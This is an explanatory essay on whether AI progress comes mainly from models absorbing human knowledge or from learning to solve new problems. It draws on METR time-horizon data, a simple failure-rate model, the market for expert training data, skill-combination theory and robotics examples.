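# Does AI progress come from absorbing human knowledge or from learning to solve new problems?

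## What is in dispute and why the progress curve cannot settle it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including answers, computer code and commands to other software. Each year's models complete longer and harder tasks than the previous year's. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, could do programming tasks that take a person about two seconds. By November 2026, the strongest models were completing tasks that take an expert about a working week. Researchers disagree about what caused this improvement.

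The *knowledge explanation* is that the gains come mainly from models absorbing more human knowledge and more examples of human work. On this view, a newer model can repair a particular database fault because its training data included more accounts of people repairing such faults. The *problem-solving explanation* is that the gains come substantially from models getting better at solving problems that the training data did not show how to solve. On this view, the newer model repairs the fault by reading the error message, forming a guess, trying something and trying again, and it would do about as well with a fault that nobody had written about.

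These are the ends of a range, and no current system sits at either end. Models do more than store text, since they can answer questions phrased in new ways, but every leading language model starts with human text. The disagreement is therefore about how much each contributes to progress. Suppose a developer had built this year's model with every improvement over last year's except new human text and new examples of human work. Someone near the knowledge end of the range would expect most of the gain to disappear, while someone near the other end would expect most of it to remain.

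The answer matters for forecasting progress in fields with few written records. If the knowledge explanation is mostly right, progress in those fields has to wait until somebody makes the records. If the problem-solving explanation is mostly right, skill that models gain in software could transfer to those fields before the records exist.

### How developers train a model, and where people come in

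The first and largest stage is *pretraining*. The developer gathers web pages, books, scientific papers and code, and trains the model to predict the next piece of text (a word or part of a word). After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. Over trillions of pieces, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and how to do many things, since the text contains worked solutions as well as conclusions. People wrote most of this text, and people decide what to filter out. The resulting model, before any reinforcement learning, is called a *base model*.

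The next stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples of good answers, which paid experts often write. A typical example is a *demonstration*, a record of a person doing a task, such as a worked solution, a program's edit history or a screen recording. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together make up *imitative learning*, because in both the model learns by reproducing text or behaviour it is given.

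*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), by contrast, trains a model on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a faulty program with tests that a correct repair will pass. The model makes many attempts at each task. The training algorithm then makes the steps in attempts that pass the check more probable and the steps in attempts that fail less probable. The developer doesn't have to show the model a solution. A simulated task with its check, built for this kind of training, is called an *RL environment*.

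It would be a mistake to think that human work stops here. People usually write the tasks and the checks, and they choose which skills to drill. The model making the attempts is itself a product of imitative learning, and if it never once succeeds at a task, the check has nothing to reward. Both sides can therefore claim RLVR. A believer in the knowledge explanation can say that a thousand environments modelled on accountants' work are a thousand more lessons in accountancy. A believer in the problem-solving explanation can reply that the model found the route by itself, and may have picked up ways of searching and checking that work outside accountancy too. (Whether RLVR creates abilities or only brings out those the base model already had is a dispute of its own.)

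### The time horizon

The best-known curve of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It plots the *time horizon*, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can run unattended for two hours, and that a model typically completes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

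Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with automatic scoring. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script, and takes three seconds. One of the longest, an eight-hour job, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by writing special code for graphics chips. Professionals with about five years' experience did most of the tasks against the clock, in over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours, and the geometric mean of the successful times became a task's length. Each model then tried each task about eight times. To the successes and failures the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve:

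$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma$ gives a probability of one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon.

The horizons grew roughly exponentially, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days. Growth has been faster since 2023, with a doubling time of 131 days according to a January 2026 revision that used more tasks (METR, 2026). The models then began to exceed what the tests could measure reliably. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval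 of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the latest figures as a horizon of about one working week for recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

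The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis on METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

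### Why a falling failure rate gives an exponential

A simple model shows how a curve like this can arise. Suppose a task consists of $n$ steps, the AI has to get every one of them right, and each step fails independently with probability $q$. The chance of finishing is then $(1-q)^n$. Setting that to one half and solving for $n$ gives the 50% horizon, in steps:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{0.69}{q}$$

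| Failure rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 0.25% | 277 | 89 |
| 0.125% | 554 | 178 |

Each halving of $q$ doubles the horizon, so the horizon grows exponentially if $q$ halves at regular intervals. If each step takes a person one minute, a failure rate of 0.5% gives a horizon of 138 minutes, which happens to be close to the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5. A horizon of forty hours, or one work week, requires a failure rate of about 0.03%, or one failed step in about 3,500.

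The failure rate per step, $q$, can be split into two factors. Suppose the AI always gets familiar steps right but sometimes fails on unfamiliar ones. If $u$ is the share of steps that are unfamiliar and $f$ is the failure rate on them, then $q = u \times f$. When $u$ and $f$ are both 10%, $q$ is 1% and the horizon is 69 steps. Suppose that over the next year the developer trains on much more human work, which lowers $u$ to 5%, but the AI gets no better at unfamiliar steps. Then $q$ falls to 0.5% and the horizon rises to 138 steps. The result is the same if the stock of human work doesn't change and $u$ stays at 10%, but the AI improves at unfamiliar steps until $f$ is 5%.

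The first history is the knowledge explanation and the second is the problem-solving explanation. Both give the same point on METR's chart. The time horizon depends on the product of $u$ and $f$, so we cannot recover the two factors from it, however precisely we measure it.

The regularity of the growth does not settle the dispute either. If $q$ falls as a power of some input, and the input grows exponentially, $q$ falls exponentially. For example, if $q$ falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of training data, a developer who quadruples the data every year halves $q$ every year. The same calculation applies if the input is computing power used for RLVR. Developers have been increasing both at once, so a chart of progress over time cannot separate their effects.

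Real tasks are not made up of equal, independent steps, and METR's data differ from the model's predictions in several places. By the table's arithmetic, an AI system's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. This would be expected if some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, though the choice of curve may explain part of the gap. The number of difficult steps in a task also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how difficulty for AI varies with human time, using 228 tasks and 26 systems, and found that it hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

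If GPT-5's failures on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours were all random slips, it would pass nearly every such task on some tries and fail it on others. According to METR, GPT-5 always solved about a third of these tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. So $q$ seems to be in good part the share of steps that a given model cannot do at all. A model may be unable to do a step because it never met anything like it or because it cannot work it out. Repeated failure looks the same in both cases, so this record does not favor the knowledge explanation.

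The human side of the scale has a similar ambiguity. Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and regular maintainers took to fix the same issues in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. A task's length therefore depends heavily on what the person already knows. METR's official times come from people new to the task, so they include both hard thinking and time spent finding out things an insider would have known.

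The same researchers also examined a sample of failed runs and sorted them by cause. In 12 of 31 runs, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in only 2 of 32. It gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with GPT-4's 8, though its tasks were harder. The researchers attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and to improvements in adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. This is some evidence of problem-solving, but a model could also learn to change course after an error from the edit histories of software projects, which contain many examples of people doing so.

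### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

Psychologists have an older distinction close to the one between $u$ and $f$. *Crystallized intelligence* is stored knowledge and practised skill, which a cook uses to make a stew she knows by heart. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to work out something unfamiliar on the spot, which she uses to make supper in a stranger's kitchen with half the ingredients missing. Roughly, the knowledge explanation attributes progress to crystallized intelligence, while the problem-solving explanation attributes a large share to fluid intelligence. The two are hard to separate, since the cook improvises well partly because she knows so much about food. Similarly, when a language model does better after reasoning for longer, the gain seems to come from fluid intelligence because no new training has taken place, but the extra reasoning may work partly by recalling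 and combining more of what the model has stored.

Two other properties are easier to test, and here the explanations predict different results. *Transfer* is improvement on a task that comes from training on different tasks, as when a pianist who takes up the organ starts ahead of other beginners. *Sample efficiency* is how little data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill. A child who plays a new card game properly after two hands is more sample-efficient than one who needs twenty. If models mostly absorb human knowledge, transfer should fade quickly as tasks get further from the training data, and each new skill should still take many examples to learn. If models have become better at solving new problems, transfer should reach further with each generation, and new skills should take fewer examples.

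The time horizon measures neither absorbed knowledge nor the ability to solve new problems, because it records whether a model succeeds but not what the model had practised. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But the steps inside a private task can still be of a kind the model has practised thousands of times.

### Origin, reach and growth

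Where an AI ability came from, how widely it applies and how fast it will grow are separate questions, but arguments about AI progress often conflate them. AlphaZero, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games, and its skill at one game was no use outside that game. Conversely, a language model may learn from human writing to try a small case before a large one, then apply that habit to problems no person has ever posed.

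Growth also depends on things such as money, computing power and the supply of practice tasks. An ability built entirely from purchased demonstrations can grow very fast as long as a developer buys more of them every year, whereas a real ability to solve new problems might improve slowly because developers lack a good way to train it.

The newest METR results are evidence about how far AI skill extends, but they are easily mistaken for evidence about where it comes from. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), recounting MIT Technology Review, reports that the November update included work that calls for judgment as well as long software tasks. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Skill at checkable software work has therefore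 not fully carried over to other work. The results leave the origin of that skill open, because a model that had taught itself to program through RLVR, by its own trial and error, could show the same weakness. RLVR is hard to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

METR has also found exponential trends in other domains, similar in shape to the software trend though at different levels. These trends could reflect one general ability, but fields could also improve side by side without helping one another, because developers gather examples and build environments in many of them at the same time. The curves describe growth over the years and kinds of task they cover, but how far they can justifiably be extended is disputed. Extending them assumes that whatever has been pushing $q$ down will keep doing so, and the reasons to expect that depend on whether the cause is a supply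 of human examples or skill at solving new problems.

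## The case that models mostly absorb human knowledge

In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers built *expert systems*, programs that followed rules taken from human specialists. To build one for diagnosing infections, programmers asked doctors how they told one infection from another and wrote the answers into the program. Some expert systems did well in narrow fields, but people had to supply every rule. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that AI companies are again building experts' knowledge into programs, on a far larger scale. Experts now supply worked examples instead of rules, and companies train models to imitate those examples.

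Companies pay people with doctorates and medical degrees to write questions, answers and the reasoning that connects them. They also commission RL environments that copy websites such as Airbnb and Amazon down to the pixel, and collect many recordings of people using such sites. Millidge compares a model trained this way to a child whose parents have drilled her for one exam since birth, and an older model to a child who has wandered in from the jungle. The two may be equally talented, but the drilled child will do far better on the exam, even on questions she hasn't seen, because she has practiced so many similar ones.

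One of his examples is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its architecture and training set-up are nearly identical to those of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, yet it is much better at almost everything developers measure. Millidge credits the data. Llama 2 learned mostly from random web pages, while Qwen3 learned from large amounts of mathematics, code and quiz questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. But much of that material was synthetic, or written by other models, so the comparison is better evidence for the importance of data over architecture than for the importance of human knowledge. Millidge says he is arguing from experience in the field, and he proposes testing his claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with equal computing power.

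The need for so many carefully made examples moved him slightly towards expecting advanced AI later. If models had the core of human learning, he reasons, developers wouldn't have to teach them human skills one by one.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued more broadly in July 2026 that imitative learning supplies most of what language models can do, and that RLVR makes a comparatively small adjustment at the end. He contrasts language models with AlphaZero, which surpassed human understanding of chess and Go without learning from any of it. A language model starts by learning from what mathematicians have written over the centuries, and RLVR then changes how it uses that knowledge.

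Part of his evidence is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Imitating people produces readable reasoning, but RLVR usually rewards only the result and does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. If RLVR had completely transformed the model, the text should have drifted towards gibberish. It has become odd in places, but people can still mostly follow it. (He also supports his conclusion with a calculation in bits of information.) The readability argument rules out a total transformation but is weaker against a partial one, because a model could learn which steps to try without changing its vocabulary much. A chess master's notes use much the same words as a beginner's, even though the master has learned which moves to consider.

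Byrnes accepts something close to that. On his account, a base model already knows reasoning moves such as pressing on, backtracking, questioning an assumption or trying another method, and RLVR teaches it when to use each one. He agrees that this matters a great deal in practice. It explains why companies devote a large share of their training compute to RLVR even if imitation supplies most of the ability, because RLVR improves the skills they sell and they know of no way to get that improvement in their best models with less compute. He expects models to be strongest where they have both human examples and automatic checks, as in debugging software.

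### How far absorbed knowledge reaches

Even if Byrnes is right about where ability comes from, it is unclear how far that ability extends beyond the examples. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis argues that it extends very little. He pictures each problem whose solution was in the training data as a point in the space of all problems, and thinks a model is competent only at those points and close to them. This would explain why a model can do one task superbly and fail at another so similar that any person who could do the first could do the second. It would also explain why models seem more general than they are, since nobody knows well what the training data contain. On this view, newer models have larger sets of templates for solving problems.

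The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) formalizes a related idea in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, where absorbed knowledge applies to a much wider range of questions. In the simplest version, a chatbot is a store of publicly answered questions. A person consults it when she doesn't know the answer and expects that someone else does. In the fuller version, a question is a list of $p$ features, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and the answer is the sum of the features, each multiplied by an unknown weight. Both people and chatbots estimate the answer to a new question from the questions they have seen.

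For example, suppose a chatbot has seen that adding three weights gives 10, that subtracting the third instead of adding it gives 6, and that subtracting only the second gives 4. It has not seen the question that subtracts both the second and the third. The answer must be 6 + 4 − 10 = 0, and the chatbot gets it exactly right.

In general, the expected squared error on a new question $\mathbf q$ is

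$$\sigma^2\,\lVert(\mathbf I-\mathbf P_Q)\,\mathbf q\rVert^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weights and $\mathbf P_Q$ picks out the part of $\mathbf q$ that some combination of earlier questions can reproduce. Only the remainder causes error. Averaged over all questions, the error is $\sigma^2(p-r)$, where $r$ is the number of independent questions the learner has seen. With 20 features there are just over a million possible questions, and 20 independent examples settle all of them.

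A system that only absorbs and combines human answers can thus answer a huge number of questions that nobody has asked. So a correct answer to a new question doesn't refute the knowledge explanation, unless answering it required something missing from the data. Real problems, however, involve noise, and most don't divide so neatly into parts that add up. Cunningham's model also can't represent progress from learning to solve new problems, because every learner in it combines examples in the same way and can improve only by seeing more of them. In the verbal version of his theory, Cunningham adds that language models extrapolate worse than people do but have seen far more, which makes them better at common problems and worse at rare ones.

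The theory predicts that novices will consult chatbots more than experts do, and that doctors will ask about law and lawyers about medicine. Use should be high in occupations where experience raises pay and where people move easily between employers, since both suggest that the same problems keep coming up. A programmer working in Python, a public language with extensive documentation, should use a chatbot more than one working on a company's private system. If pay differences come from differences in knowledge, chatbots should raise average wages and lower the highest ones. They could even lower measured GDP, because people would do for themselves what they used to pay others to do.

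Cunningham points out that some uses fit his model poorly, such as asking for an alphabetized list, which the user could easily make. The model also describes advisers better than agents, because an agent that can open a private system, read its code and try things may find the missing answers as it works. High use by novices would be weak evidence for either side of the dispute, since novices would consult a brilliant problem-solver too. Heavy use by experts on undocumented problems would be stronger evidence.

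The theory offers an explanation for why models pass a profession's exams before they can do its work: exam questions resemble published ones, but a firm's daily problems don't. The gap remained in November 2026. Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that it had tested six models on real tasks from its own research staff. None of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its capabilities index, met its standard for an employee. But real tasks depend on things only insiders know, so a very clever newcomer might have failed some of them too.

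Psychologists had described language models in similar terms before the current spending on expert data. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) called them cultural technologies, which help people pass on what others have found out. Libraries do this too, without being considered intelligent. They gave models and children problems that required discovering new tools and working out unfamiliar causal structures, and concluded that text and images alone might not be enough for the kinds of innovation a small child can produce. The paper's full title qualifies its claim about what models cannot do with "(Yet)", and the models tested came before RLVR became standard. The paper still clearly distinguishes transmitting a discovery from making one.

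### Why good performance may prove little

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from July 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that many people had overlooked one lesson of language models, which is that the tasks they perform may require less general intelligence than expected. When a program does something that used to require intelligence, he considers this conclusion as reasonable as the conclusion that the program is more intelligent than expected.

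Success at a task is weaker evidence of a general mind when there is more human data for that task. Suppose that a general mind would pass a bar exam 95% of the time, and that a system that had only absorbed law books and old exams would pass 90% of the time. A pass would then multiply the odds in favor of a general mind by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Before anyone had built a system of the second kind, most people would have put its chance of passing near zero, so a pass would have seemed decisive evidence of a general mind.

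Benson-Tilsen distinguishes copying an idea from originating it, which he calls having it *originarily*. A child forms the concept of a chair largely for herself and later attaches the word to it. He argues that language models instead get most of their concepts from what people have written. That writing also leaves out most of the work behind it. Mathematicians, for example, publish their proofs but not the hundreds of false starts and half-ideas they dropped within seconds, so a model that learns from proofs gets little training in discovery.

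His opponent, the researcher Abram Demski, replied that models have some fluid intelligence and that it is growing. He cited an experiment in which a model saw only a function's inputs and outputs and could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought the model was attaching a label to concepts it already had. Demski complained that replying this way risks calling whatever AI hasn't done yet fundamental. He also argued that imitation may stop at what people can do, but that with RLVR a developer can test for performance far above the human level and train towards it.

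They also argued over an analogy between AI progress and water rising behind a dam. Demski worried that the water was rising exponentially and would soon spill over. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water was rising because somebody had opened another dam upstream, which could not open any further. In his version, the upstream water was the existing stock of human data, so the recent rise was not a basis for predicting the next one.

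METR's time horizons grew faster after 2025 and have reached about one working week, though one might have expected progress to slow if models mostly absorb human knowledge. Companies have certainly been paying people to produce data that did not exist before, and supporters of the knowledge explanation can reply that this gave models more human knowledge to absorb.

### Broad knowledge and weak reasoning

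The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt holds a milder version of the knowledge explanation, in which models do reason, but not very well for systems that can do so much. In his account, models make up for low fluid intelligence with very broad knowledge and strong rules of thumb, most of them specific to a single field. He thinks people overrate models because they judge them as they would a person. A human who knew graduate-level chemistry, law and medicine would have to be extremely bright, since people have limited time and memory. A model can train for much longer and store much more, so the same knowledge is weaker evidence of its ability to reason.

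Greenblatt further divides fluid intelligence into adapting quickly within a task and learning efficiently over a longer period, and he thinks models are relatively better at the first. In a variant of this view that gives RLVR a larger role, practice on a topic produces something that works like real fluid intelligence within that topic, but elsewhere the model relies on the weaker reasoning it got from pretraining. On either view, a developer could keep widening the range of topics on which models seem intelligent without making them much better at anything new.

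Progress could still be fast on this view. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research fully within about six years, partly because companies will train heavily on the relevant tasks. Another, more cautious 2026 version of the view holds that if fluid intelligence improves slowly and general text runs short, companies will have to choose which fields to collect data for. Abilities would then grow unevenly, fastest where companies want them most and where a computer can simulate or check the work. Its author gave only about a 20% chance that this would seriously hold AI back.

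### The trade in expert work

Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruiting business, now hires lawyers, doctors, writers and scientists to help train and evaluate models. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), which summarizes a report by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build large models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts, which would be about $400 million for those six months. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would pay for about four million hours of work.

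Mercor is one of several such firms. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion a year in gross revenue from AI training, up from $550 million, Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Millidge put the annual revenues of two older firms, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each in 2025. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to sell to Chinese developers, as Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

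There are no good statistics for the whole market. *Feeding the machine*, a feature article from December 2025, gives rough estimates from investors and insiders of over $10 billion for that year, nearly all of it from about five companies. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue estimates that outside vendors sell roughly $7 billion a year, excluding what the labs do themselves, and thinks this could easily grow more than tenfold by 2030.

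Part of the money buys RL environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. They found that mathematics and coding came first, and that demand is now growing for office work such as navigating the sales software Salesforce, filing reports and editing spreadsheets. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a replica website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Five hundred of these would cost only $10 million, so a $1 billion budget would presumably go mostly to more elaborate environments and harder tasks.

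No published figure separates spending on environments from spending on examples to imitate, and the two are getting harder to tell apart. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). DePue notes that human experts already write a large share of the hard tasks for reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis describes developers saving the records of a model's runs in an environment and using them in later stages of training, so that a new model learns by imitating another model's attempts rather than a person's.

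Whether this spending is large depends on what it is compared with. Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that human data probably costs developers more than training compute. Millidge thought that labs spent considerably less on data than on compute. These claims may be compatible, because labs also use a lot of compute for experiments and for serving customers.

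### What the spending implies

Developers' spending on expert-written tasks is good evidence against the strongest version of the problem-solving explanation. If training a model on software also made it good at accountancy, developers would not pay accountants to write thousands of tasks. They evidently don't expect that to happen, or not soon enough to matter. Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, says labs need very many of them because reinforcement learning requires far more examples than a human researcher does to learn the same thing.

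But this spending doesn't mean that human knowledge accounts for most of the progress. A law firm has to teach a new graduate how its clients like their contracts written, however well she reasons, so we can't judge her ability from the firm's training budget. Some of the money also pays experts to grade a model's answers for evaluations, which measures what the model can do and may not teach it anything.

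With environments, the human contribution can also be very small compared with what the model does with it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts a task 64 times in each training run, that each attempt takes 500,000 tokens (pieces of text), and that developers use the task in five runs. At $15 per million tokens, the computing costs $480 per run and $2,400 in all. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, uses this figure to argue that labs should pay more for good ones. The same assumptions imply 320 attempts and 160 million tokens of trial and error for every task that a person writes. The person decides what to practise and what counts as success, but it would be strange to say that she also supplies everything the model learns from those attempts.

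Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models grow more capable. The article announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody has a commercial interest in the claim, though Mercor's revenues so far support it. But demand would rise under either explanation of AI progress. If models mainly absorb knowledge, developers have to buy it for one profession after another. Demand would also rise if models are becoming better problem-solvers, because they would outgrow easy tasks and only experts could write ones hard enough to be worth practising. Developers do not publish how many tasks they need to bring a model up to standard in a new profession, or whether that number is falling, which would be more informative.

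### What the knowledge explanation has to explain

Ruthenis wrote that if AI solved mathematics, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and that it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has since settled open problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the solutions cannot have been in the training data.

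The knowledge explanation is still compatible with this if it claims only that the models absorbed the ideas used in the solutions, not the solutions themselves. Byrnes observes that mathematicians with the right background can follow the new results using concepts they already have, without the years of study a student would need to enter a new field. So the models may have combined human ideas in ways nobody had tried, much as Cunningham's chatbot answers a question it has never seen. But human mathematicians mostly work like this too. If recombining known ideas is enough to settle famous conjectures, it is hard to say what problem-solving ability the models supposedly lack.

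Benson-Tilsen used different tests. He predicted that over the next few years language models probably would not come up on their own with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of their colleagues, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of 2025 with 300 times less training data. (He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times.) Proving someone else's conjecture would not meet the mathematical test, although a hard proof may require a new concept. The training-data test bears most directly on the dispute, because a system that could learn that much from so little data would no longer depend on a vast store of human examples.

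Progress on long tasks is also hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's account. In March 2025 he wrote that software agents broke down once a codebase became complex enough, and he took this as a sign that models could not stay focused when a problem went beyond their memorized templates. Agents now complete software tasks that take an expert a week. His account can explain this only if developers have since supplied templates for nearly every step of such work. That is quite possible in software, given how much they have spent on it. But then models should have improved much less in fields where nobody bought examples or built training environments.

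## The case that models have learned to solve new problems

A model trained only on human text can still do things that nobody in the text did, because it can combine skills. Someone who can write sonnets and knows how a carburetor works can write a sonnet about carburetors without ever having read one. If models can do this too, developers need to supply examples of the skills that tasks require, but not of every task.

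### Combining skills

Suppose a task can call for any five of 1,000 basic skills. The number of possible combinations is

$$\binom{1000}{5} = \frac{1000\cdot 999\cdot 998\cdot 997\cdot 996}{5!} \approx 8.25\times 10^{12}$$

or 8.25 trillion. A training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, cut into 500-token passages, has 30 billion passages. If every passage shows a different combination, the corpus covers about 0.4% of them. A model that could handle even a tenth of the combinations would have to manage at least 96% of those without an example.

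This result depends on how many skills a passage uses. A passage that uses ten skills contains 252 different sets of five, and 30 billion such passages with randomly drawn skills would include about 60% of the combinations at least once. The conclusion is much more secure for larger combinations. With 10,000 skills taken eight at a time, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ combinations. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would include fewer than one in 200 million of them, even if every 500-token passage used fifty skills.

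Those larger numbers come from *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023), which tries to explain how a model could become good at combinations of skills it has never seen. Arora and Goyal represent language as a network that links each piece of text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. To understand one of their examples, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," a reader has to work out who "they" are, follow the "because" and know something about councils and protests. Arora and Goyal assume that each text requires a random selection of skills, so every skill appears alongside many others. If a model then misunderstands only a small share of texts, it must be fairly good at most skills, because its errors can't all be concentrated in a large number of them.

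The same reasoning extends to combinations of skills. If a model misunderstands 10% of texts and a larger model misunderstands 5%, the larger model will fail on at most 10% of random pairs of texts, so it does at least as well on pairs as the smaller model did on single texts. A pair of texts draws on twice as many skills, so the argument that guarantees the smaller model is competent at single skills also guarantees the larger model is competent at pairs of skills. In practice, making a model and its training corpus ten times larger roughly halves its avoidable errors, and should therefore double the number of skills it can combine. Three such increases, such as from 10 billion training tokens to 10 trillion, would take a model from single skills to sets of eight.

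Arora and Goyal's theory gives some support to the problem-solving explanation because larger models get better at combining, whereas every learner in Cunningham's knowledge-sharing model combines examples in the same way. But larger models improve partly because they train on more human text, so someone who favors the knowledge explanation could accept the whole theory. The theory also assumes that errors fall, without explaining how a model achieves this, and it predicts competence only on text similar to the training text.

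*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested chatbots on random combinations of skills and topics, drawn from a list of 101 skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and a list of 100 fairly rare topics, such as beekeeping. The model had to write a few sentences on one topic using several skills. One task asked for a text about dueling with a metaphor, some everyday physics, a self-serving bias and a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is mostly true to a particular case). GPT-4 wrote about a duelist who thinks his victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and would blame any defeat on the uneven battlefield. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes on average for tasks with four skills.

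In the harshest version of the test, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of tasks with five skills and 8% of tasks with six, while the other models could hardly manage three. GPT-4's training data was secret, so the researchers used a public corpus to estimate how often each skill and topic occurs. They estimated that such a corpus would contain at most 7% of the five-skill tasks and 0.1% of the six-skill tasks. On that estimate, at least a third of GPT-4's five-skill successes and nearly all of its six-skill successes must have been new combinations. The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues could check only for pairs. If writers who use one skill tend to use several, the corpus contains more of these combinations than they estimated.

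All of these counts also assume that the skills are *separable*, meaning that anyone who has each skill can combine them without more training. This is often false for people. Someone who can juggle and ride a unicycle usually can't do both at once. Some verbal skills seem to be separable for models. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) taught a small model two kinds of logical argument that it had been bad at, using 300 examples of each and none that contained both. The model could then write short texts that used both, with high accuracy. This is far from showing that the skills in a week's programming work are separable, because the parts of that work constrain one another much more than two arguments in a paragraph do.

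### Robots and tasks nobody demonstrated

It is easier to check what a model was trained on in robotics. No collection of recorded robot movements is as large as the text on the internet, so companies collect much of the training data themselves and can search it. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, argues that once a model generalizes well enough, it starts combining what it has learned in new ways.

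Sergey Levine gave an example from language models in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the International Phonetic Alphabet is used almost only to show how single words are pronounced, but a language model can write a whole recipe in it. He had seen similar behavior in his company's robots. A laundry robot that had accidentally picked up two T-shirts threw one back into the bin and folded the other, and a robot whose shopping bag tipped over stood it up again. The company had not set out to collect data for either behavior.

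Levine has since qualified the T-shirt example. In The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, a 2026 interview, he said that with some detective work one could trace the behavior to a piece of training data. The robot still had to recognize when the behavior was useful, which a recording of someone putting a shirt back does not fully teach.

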